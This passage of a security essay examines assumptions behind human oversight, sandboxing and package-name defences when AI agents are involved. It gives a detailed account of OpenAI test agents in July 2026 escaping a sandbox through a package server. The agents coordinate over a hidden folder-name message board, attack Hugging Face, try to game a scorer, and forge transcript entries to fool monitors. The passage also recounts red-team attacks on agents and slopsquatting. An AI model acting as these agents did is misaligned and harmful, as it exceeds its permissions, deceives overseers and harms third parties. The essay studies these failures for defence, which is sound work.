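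The operator was streaming a television show. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The fault was therefore controllable by an attentive operator, but she was not paying attention and the design had no adequate fallback.

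The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She broke a clear rule against using a phone, but the crash also shows problems with supervision beyond her own conduct. Uber had a camera pointed at her seat, and supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator who had ridden in each car. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, the kind of record that makes a supervisor complacent. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's conduct and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It had also found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes,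 in Florida and California, involving ordinary drivers of partly automated cars.

If a safety case assumes that every operator will stay alert, one inattentive operator disproves that assumption, though one crash cannot show how often supervisors fail. Research had contradicted that assumption decades before the crash, so the verdict is "never valid".

When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in the car and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The automatic braking seems the most dependable of these changes because it doesn't require anyone to pay attention. The camera can detect an operator looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

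### Approving 97 per cent of requests

An AI agent that asks permission before it acts seems to avoid the time pressure that the driver faced in Tempe. The agent waits for an answer, so the person can take an hour to decide.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a developer's computer, and a harmful command might delete files or send a password to a stranger. It originally asked for the user's approval by default. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent.

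Neither figure shows that users were careless. If 97 per cent of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would have approved 97 per cent of all commands. A study can measure whether people catch harmful commands only if it includes some.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Mackworth's observers also got worse over time, though they still caught far more than these testers did.

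Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a language-model classifier decides whether to allow each command. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused six of the 116 it missed; they would have refused about 16 if the two had erred independently. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, provided that people were no less careful when they knew that a classifier was also checking.

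The experiment's testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than developers at work. Anthropic also ran the experiment in support of a product it was about to make the default, and no independent group has yet repeated it. However, the gap is so large that a moderate bias would not reverse the result, and users' behaviour on their own computers also supports it. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about a kind of command.

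An office that relies on a person to approve each of an agent's actions is relying on an assumption that was "never valid", because people were clicking through browser security warnings long before AI agents existed. AI has increased the number of approval requests, since an agent can produce hundreds of commands that a developer would once have typed, and presumably thought about, one at a time.

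The classifier is not a complete substitute for human review. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions at Anthropic, though with so small a sample the true rate could be about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic conceded that auto mode might be less safe for someone who reviews every command carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

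The classifier is given the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier performed worse on the real cases. The same design applies to human reviewers, and it fits the advice to show a second approver the invoice but not the first approver's reasons.

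### When a person improves on the machine

Approving commands is one of many ways people and AI systems work together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

Hedges' *g* allows comparison between tasks with different scoring systems by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If the scores follow a normal distribution, a *g* of −0.23 means that a randomly chosen result from a combination would beat one from the better party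 alone about 44 per cent of the time.

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | *g* = −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | *g* = 0.19, not statistically significant |
| People better than the AI | *g* = 0.46 |
| AI better than people | *g* = −0.54 |

Two tasks from a single study illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's advice, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence level made no significant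 difference on average.

These results fit the approval experiment, in which the classifier was far better than the testers. But they are weaker evidence about supervision than they may appear. The experiments varied greatly, they predate current models, and most asked people to judge a series of ordinary cases rather than wait for a rare failure. A supervisor may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, such as being accountable for a decision.

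The payments office could use the finding to divide the work between the clerk and the agent. The clerk should decide the cases where she knows more, such as whether a builder finished the roof he is charging for. She should not have the last word on every case where the agent is better, such as comparing 400 account numbers with the suppliers' records. Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the benefit is not established.

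### Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, credit and policing. Once the duty applies, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

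Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, had criticised such rules before the Act was final. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them and that, as a result, the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency may then adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected and blame the overseer when it fails.

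Article 14 names automation bias, which partly answers the first criticism. But being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, as the small effect of phishing training suggests. The two-person requirement also depends on each person judging independently, and two officers looking at the same convincing match may not do so.

Green describes a case in which human oversight helped. At a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made software display wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were more likely to overrule a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, and judging such cases was their ordinary work.

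Defenders of human oversight can reply, citing cases like this one, that supervision works if people do it rarely, have the information they need and get enough time. Green's own comments on Gmail's spam protection partly support them. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports him saying that the people who review such decisions have many cases and a tight schedule. Another hint is that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Plans arrive less often, and each describes a whole piece of work. However, a user may reject a plan because she wants something different, not because she has spotted a danger.

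The reply is persuasive about information and time, but "rarely" needs qualifying. In Tempe the driver had to watch continuously for rare dangers, which makes it very hard to stay attentive. A person who gets a few questions a day, each with a fair chance of being serious, has a much easier job.

An office could make that change by having a classifier screen an agent's commands before a person reviews them. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. A person who has to approve every command, and who performs like Anthropic's testers, will stop one or two of the ten. Now suppose a classifier first stops 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and wrongly stops 0.4 per cent of the safe ones, the rate Anthropic measured in its own traffic for an earlier version. It will stop about 49 commands, of which nine, or nearly one in five, are dangerous. The person can then spend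 ten minutes on each of the 49 in one working day.

Nobody has tested whether people would catch most of the nine. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system. The payments office could get such evidence by planting forgeries, provided that it tests the clerk at the end of a long day as well as at the start.

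Even if she stopped every dangerous command she was shown, about one in ten would never reach her, because the classifier would let it through. Limiting the damage from those commands requires a control that doesn't depend on anyone noticing them, such as payment software that refuses transfers above a fixed daily total.

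## Sandboxes and least privilege: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Operating systems protect whole computers using the idea behind a daily cap on transfers. Once many people shared one machine, its designers could not vouch for every user and program, so they built systems meant to stay safe whatever those users and programs did.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A threat model based on sandboxes and least privilege should hold up better than most when AI is added, because it doesn't rely on anyone's motives or attention. Either OpenAI had applied the threat model badly, or the threat model left something out.

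### The language model as an untrusted user

The core of an operating system, called the kernel, controls the disk, the memory and the network. To open a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, which checks whether the program's user has permission. The kernel also gives each running program its own area of memory, which other programs cannot read. A sandbox restricts a program further, to only a few files and connections. These limits follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs.

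The kernel makes the same checks whether a program is faulty or malicious. But the protection works only if every route to a protected file passes through a check and the checking software has no exploitable flaw.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. It treats the language model as an untrusted user, because prompt injection could make the model request anything. The runtime, the ordinary software that passes the model's requests to its tools, does the kernel's job. In a payments office, the runtime would block an invoice agent from opening the payroll file, however good a reason the model gave.

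The researchers looked for nine protections:

- a narrow, fixed interface to files and hardware
- separation between tasks
- sandboxing
- permissions for each add-on
- network filtering
- programming languages that prevent common memory errors
- a small trusted core
- logs that resist tampering
- a barrier between data and instructions

Researchers examined four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. OpenClaw is the best known. IronClaw is a rewrite that puts security first, Nanobot is small by design, and NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. None of the four deliberately separated one task from another. Each tool's output went into the same text that the model read before using the next tool, so a malicious result could steer everything the agent did afterward.

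Pirch and colleagues then tried 16 attacks, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the attacks tested sandboxing, for example by trying to steal stored passwords. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but only two of 15 attempts worked on the other three agents. Another five attacks tested the separation between users or between add-ons, and 11 of the 13 applicable attempts succeeded against the same three agents. In all four agents, one user could read another user's conversations. Developers had isolated the agents from the computer fairly well but had barely separated one user's work from another's.

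Pirch and colleagues chose the attacks themselves and mostly used the recommended settings, so the counts are not a ranking of the products' overall safety. The main experiment used only one language model, but when they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, some after rewording. That supports their view that the weaknesses are in the software around the model.

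### Four failures that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's own testers on a range of agents. The testers repeatedly found the same four faults: agents answered unauthorized users, had tools that could run any command, could connect to any internet address, and held passwords or access tokens in readable form.

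Each fault made the others worse. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so a colleague could use the credentials or take them for later. The testers often got what they wanted by telling an agent that they were administrators or were debugging it. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine.

Strict limits on outgoing connections helped by forcing the testers to do everything through the agent's chat window, which was slower and less reliable. They could still get the agent to reveal passwords there, because a network filter doesn't stop the agent from reading a secret and repeating it in the chat.

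NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping long-lived secrets away from agents. When a task needs a credential, the agent should get one that covers only that task and expires soon. The payments agent, for example, might get a token that can read today's invoices until midnight instead of the chief accountant's password.

NVIDIA gives no counts, and its article promotes NVIDIA's own sandbox. NemoClaw resisted only five of the 16 attacks, so buying a sandbox is evidently not enough. But NVIDIA's advice to enforce limits outside the model matches that of Pirch and colleagues, who have no product to sell.

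### A hacking test that reached another company

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, the agent must exploit a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its products. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 names two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

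Each run had its own container, a closed space with its own files and tools and no direct connection to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers reach an internal package server, which stored copies of public software and could fetch more. OpenAI meant these controls to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and to track what each model did on the network.

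On 8 July agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package server. Two days later one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset. On 11 July agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and then run the agents' commands. By 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out, the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

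The agents were trying to pass the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up a way to communicate, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They avoided relying on these flags because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a check on how an agent obtained its flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not installed that check, so the agents could have cheated to get a perfect score without attacking Hugging Face.

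### Separate containers, one shared server

OpenAI had assumed that the runs were separate. During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

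An earlier message board had started in May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking any other agent to upload it. In July the agents wrote their messages as folder names. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the permissions for installing packages also let them create folders that every other agent could see.

The agents then set up mailboxes, divided work and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

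Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so a lone agent learns nothing useful from watching the scorer. On the board, an agent could leave behind a small program that reported on the scorer after the agent's run ended. Other agents risked crashing their own targets. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have, but say it is hard to know how much the cooperation helped overall.

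Butler Lampson described this weakness in 1973, when he pointed out that a confined program can leak information through anything it shares with another program, even whether a file is locked. The assumption that separate containers keep runs apart was therefore "never valid" where the containers shared a server. OpenAI had also given many of the containers the same password to that server. A payments office with two invoice agents should check what both can write to, since a comment field in the supplier database would also let them exchange messages.

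### A narrow path to the internet

On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its container tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through the package server instead.

That server was useful because it could fetch things from outside, so "no internet access" meant no access except through one large and complicated program. The arrangement was only as secure as that program, which had several previously unreported flaws. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server. It rebuilt the server, removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited, but the agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

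The safety of this path was "not established" when OpenAI came to rely on it, unless hostile experts had attacked the server before the agents did. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the server, which showed that the path was not safe.

### When the program looks for a way out

An ordinary research program may crash or fill a disk, but it does not search the firewall for a way out. It was therefore reasonable to assume that such a program would not try to escape its container, but that assumption is no longer valid for agents.

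The test gave them a reason to look. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40 per cent.

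Training had also rewarded this kind of search. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it was continuing anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and obeyed when another agent vetoed this as social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

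Instructions seem to matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software that it uses in its commercial programming product, and their attacks on infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, but a sandbox for testing hackers should not depend on good instructions.

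### Transcripts with false entries

OpenAI records each run in a transcript, which contains the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. To fool the scorer, some agents developed ways to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined. All were small, obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another. They saw no agent succeed in erasing the record of its earlier actions, though they could have missed subtler changes.

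OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. Both could be true if the agent's machine sent back false information and the logs recorded it accurately. The logs would then be wrong about what happened even though nobody had altered them.

Intruders hid their activity long before AI, so it was "never valid" to assume that a machine under an intruder's control reports its activity accurately. Tampering with logs also worked on three of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked. In their experiments, they monitored file and network activity from the kernel, without relying on the agent's reports.

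The METR inquiry had other limits besides the unreliable transcripts. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment, but they considered whether harsh wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Their data covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

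The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The counts are therefore best read as estimates. The outline of events is more certain because, according to OpenAI, Hugging Face's own investigation found the address of OpenAI's package server and some of the same stolen credentials.

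### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI also relied on alarms to bring a timely response. Staff had several warnings:

| Date | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the server |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the internal network and using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
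| 5 July | Agents had administrator control of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Accounts linked to the server were behaving oddly | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The monitoring software raised the alarm on 27 June, a day after agents first took control of the server and two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Staff also identified the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance at the time. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer.

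OpenAI now has software that monitors agents' written reasoning, and says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the tests, so a new rule may matter more. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June somebody had to make a case for stopping.

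It has not been established whether OpenAI's staff would have responded faster to the alarms if the intruder had been human. They might have recognised a stranger on the network as an attack more readily than a misbehaving test.

### Bad application or missing threat?

There is a strong case that the operating-system model was sound and OpenAI applied it badly. Sharing one password among many runs breaks the rule of least privilege, as does letting untrusted code reach a complicated server with internet access. On 19 July agents took over another machine through a publicly known flaw. OpenAI itself says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". Colluding programs are also a familiar problem for operating-system designers, and a correct permission check gives the same answer to one program as to a thousand working together.

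The counterargument is that such checks look at one request at a time. If each agent in a payments office may approve up to $10,000, six agents can split a fraudulent $50,000 bill and approve every part within the rules. Clerks have also split invoices this way, but they first had to find willing colleagues. At OpenAI, an agent that created a folder had permission to do so, and only someone looking at all the folders together could have seen that the agents were forming an organisation.

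The comparison with operating systems also misses that a model can retain habits from training. When an ordinary program ends and the system clears its memory, nothing of it remains. OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July erased the old messages, but the research model had trained while agents were using the earlier board, and its agents built a new one on 8 July. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, so the habit was probably in the model, where cleaning the sandbox would not remove it.

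The first case better explains how the agents got out, because the flaws were in particular pieces of software and single agents made some of the key discoveries, including the first way to extract files from Hugging Face. Cooperation better explains how far the attack went, since one agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others within hours. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to the same number of agents, preventing them from sharing anything, and counting how many escape.

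An office does not need to wait for that experiment. It can fix the shared password and set its limits for all agents together, so that the daily cap applies to the office's total payments.

### Would the sandbox have held a human?

A skilled human tester could probably have escaped the sandbox too, since professionals regularly find unknown flaws in server software and this server had several. But professional testers have careers to protect, and one given an impossible task would tell a manager rather than break out. The sandbox's strength against a determined expert was "not established", because the people who might have tested it that way had good reasons not to try escaping.

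The chance of an escape depends on the number of testers as well as their skill. If only one tester in 10,000 would find a way out alone, a team of five has about one chance in 2,000. With 20,000 independent runs at the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If the agents share a message board, one that succeeds can post its method for the others to use. A sandbox that was adequate for a few contractors may therefore be inadequate for a large batch of agents, even if each agent is much less skilled than a contractor.

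### What held, and what OpenAI changed

Several controls besides the block on direct connections also held. Agents broke into a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud company, but did not reach Modal's own platform from there. They planted a false software image on OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI found no sign that any other run had used it. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached its live systems.

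Least privilege also worked in some cases. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials from a Hugging Face machine that let it read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's system denied its broader requests. Agents running the research model found more powerful credentials elsewhere, so the narrow permissions on some credentials only slowed the group down.

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut the test environment off from the package server. It later removed the server from that environment. It also required every run to use a small virtual machine, a stronger barrier than a container alone. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

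The longer plan assumes that agents may already control a machine or even a whole cluster. High-risk runs get two independent layers of network isolation and may not reach the internet through another service, except for a store of cached pages for tasks that need it. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services shared between runs, which addresses both the message board and the escape route. It plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly, because a safe configuration may become unsafe within a month.

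Monitoring the agents' reasoning is a less certain remedy. It would have worked in July because the agents wrote down their plans openly. Wijk and colleagues noticed that they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even while falsifying their commands. Later models may disguise theirs. The new procedure also still needs a person to respond to the alert. In August OpenAI was working on software that would end a test if nobody responded.

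## Package names: defences built around human typing errors

OpenAI's test containers needed a package server because most programs depend on code that other people have published. Programmers share this code in packages, each doing a common job such as reading a PDF. A developer who types `npm install axios` gets the package named axios from npm, the public registry for JavaScript. PyPI is the equivalent for Python. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) counts about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI. Anyone with an email address can add a package, because neither registry reviews first uploads.

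Installing a package can immediately run its publisher's code on the developer's computer, so installing the wrong one can do harm before the developer notices the mistake. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a harmful package under a likely misspelling of a popular name and waits for someone to make that typo. *SpellBound* (2020), which proposes a defence, lists real cases such as axois for axios and comander for commander.

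### Counting the edits between two names

A typing error usually produces a name close to the intended one, so a defender can look for new packages whose names nearly match popular ones. The usual measure is the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Comander is one edit from commander, because it needs one more "m". Axois is two edits from axios, because swapping two neighbouring letters takes two substitutions.

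Flagging names by edit distance alone produces too many false alarms. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found about 326,000 pairs of npm packages whose names differed by one character. Most were presumably legitimate, since short names are often similar by chance. It did find typosquats among names of ten or more characters, including an imitation of agario-client whose publisher had altered its description to match the original.

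Later tools therefore also check popularity, and warn a developer who is about to install an obscure package whose name resembles a popular one. *SpellBound* adds patterns taken from past attacks, such as doubled letters and reordered words. The check for reordered words is necessary because a person could easily confuse import-mysql with mysql-import, even though the names are ten edits apart.

*A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) reports that TypoGard, a tool of this kind, was 99.4 per cent accurate. Accuracy is a weak measure here because typosquats are rare, so a tool that never raised an alarm would also be right nearly all the time. TypoGard also caught a previously unknown attack, a package named loadsh that imitated the popular lodash. This is better evidence, because TypoGard's designers could not have fitted their rules to that case.

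People also made mistakes unrelated to typing. In 2021 a researcher showed that companies' tools would fetch a stranger's public package if it had the same name as a private one, an attack called dependency confusion. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a project's official instructions and finding that they named a package that did not exist. But the assumption that a mistyped name is close to the intended one was well supported.

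### Packages that models invent

When a developer asks an AI coding assistant for a program, the answer often includes packages to install, some of which may not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; published at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples from questions on a programmers' forum and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from install commands and by asking each model what its code required, then compared the names with lists from the two registries.

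Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 19.7 per cent were not on the lists of existing packages. The average share was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open-source ones. The models produced 205,474 different invented names.

An attacker can publish a harmful package under a name invented by an AI model, just as he can under a misspelling of a real one. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for the use of invented names in April 2025, according to *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, an article in the Czech trade publication Root.cz.

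The attacker has to register a name before a victim's assistant suggests it, so he needs names that recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The name came back every time for 43 per cent of the prompts and never for 39 per cent. An attacker can therefore ask a model common questions repeatedly and keep the names that always return, without seeing a victim's conversation. Churilov collected about 200,000 answers for roughly $1,160, and registering a package is free. But developers word their questions differently, so a name will probably recur less often in practice than it did with identical prompts.

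Most of these names are too far from real ones for an edit-distance filter to catch. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 13.4 per cent of 76,489 invented Python names were within two edits of a real package, while 48.6 per cent were at least six edits away. A model may combine two real names. For example, react-codeshift joins parts of react-codemod and jscodeshift, and is five edits from the first and six from the second.

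Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of typing errors and 13 per cent of invented names. If people type every name themselves, it catches 95 per cent of the mistakes. If assistants invent four out of five of the mistaken names, it catches 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 13, or about 29 per cent. The rate falls even though the filter, the developer's honesty and the attacker's aim of profiting from other people's mistakes are unchanged, and the assistant need not be hostile.

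The assumption that a mistaken name resembles the intended one is therefore "no longer valid" where assistants choose packages, although nobody's motives have changed. An analyst who looked only for new attackers would miss this, so the re-checking procedure also covers typical mistakes.

### The same test on newer models

Churilov ran the same prompts on five models in April 2026. Invented names made up from 3.6 per cent of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best commercial model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so the leading companies seem to have made little progress, though DeepSeek's open model had caught up with commercial models.

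The comparison is rough. Churilov took many names from import statements, which Spracklen and colleagues had avoided because a package and the module inside it can have different names. An earlier version of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as invented names, and fixing this and other errors lowered every rate by about a fifth. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training. Companies have released stronger models since the test.

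Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, and found that 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they named did not exist. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on the user's own machine, about 11 per cent of the packages named did not exist, and a similar share existed but looked suspicious. A company that uses a small local model to keep its code private may therefore get a higher rate of nonexistent packages than one that uses a leading commercial model.

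All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. Asking a second vendor's model would not help with these names, because it would make the same error. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' assistants.

Edit distance appears to do better on this set, since 54 of the 104 names are one edit from a registered package. When Churilov allowed two edits, the count rose to 81, mostly because the registries are so crowded. Both counts cover matches to any of about five million packages, including obscure ones, so a filter that compares new names only with popular packages would catch fewer.

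### Demonstrations and attacks

Researchers have shown several times that people and AI agents will install packages with invented names. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado noticed models recommending a nonexistent Python package named huggingface-cli. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024 and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. The security company Aikido reports that Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

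The name react-codeshift spread further. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, reports that 237 public code repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it when he claimed it as a demonstration in January 2026. People had copied and translated the instruction files without checking the name, and the empty package he published began to receive downloads. In another demonstration, which Kovacs reported in July 2026 in *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, researchers used invented names to make popular AI assistants run an attacker's code.

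The best-documented candidate for a real attack is PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages that began in August 2025. The packages collected email addresses and details of developers' systems, and hid their harmful code from scanners by fetching it from elsewhere. According to Koi Security, which exposed the campaign in October, npm removed 21 packages in August, but the operator uploaded dozens more. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Koi believes the operator chose names that language models invent.

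PhantomRaven is real malware, but Koi's explanation of its package names is an interpretation and does not seem to fit all of them. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* analyses one package named petstore-integration-test, which reached version 99.0.0. A very high version number is a well-known way to make a public package outrank a company's private one, so this package looks more like dependency confusion. Evidence that victims installed PhantomRaven packages because an assistant had suggested them would settle the matter, but these reports contain none.

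Churilov also checked 2,282 of the invented names and found that 25 had become real packages within about six months. One had contained malware, according to a public database, and npm had replaced it with a placeholder. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, though the registries had since removed that malware.

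Even the malware record does not prove a criminal attack. According to OpenSourceMalware, bug-bounty researchers, whom companies pay to find flaws, accounted for 25 to 41 per cent of the malicious packages added to the same database between October 2024 and January 2025. It also calls the package Events Channel, which had 168,000 downloads, a weaponised invention. The danger is well demonstrated, but how often criminals exploit it is "not established".

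Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, so it was possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. Somebody registered about 1 per cent of the names in each group, published and unpublished. The groups were small, so the test could reliably have detected only a rise to at least about 10 per cent.

### Which remedies depend on the kind of mistake

Checking that a suggested package exists, as developers are often advised to do, doesn't protect them if an attacker has registered it. The check only catches missing packages, which would fail to install anyway. Typosquatted packages also pass it, so the assumption that a package on a public registry is the right one was "never valid".

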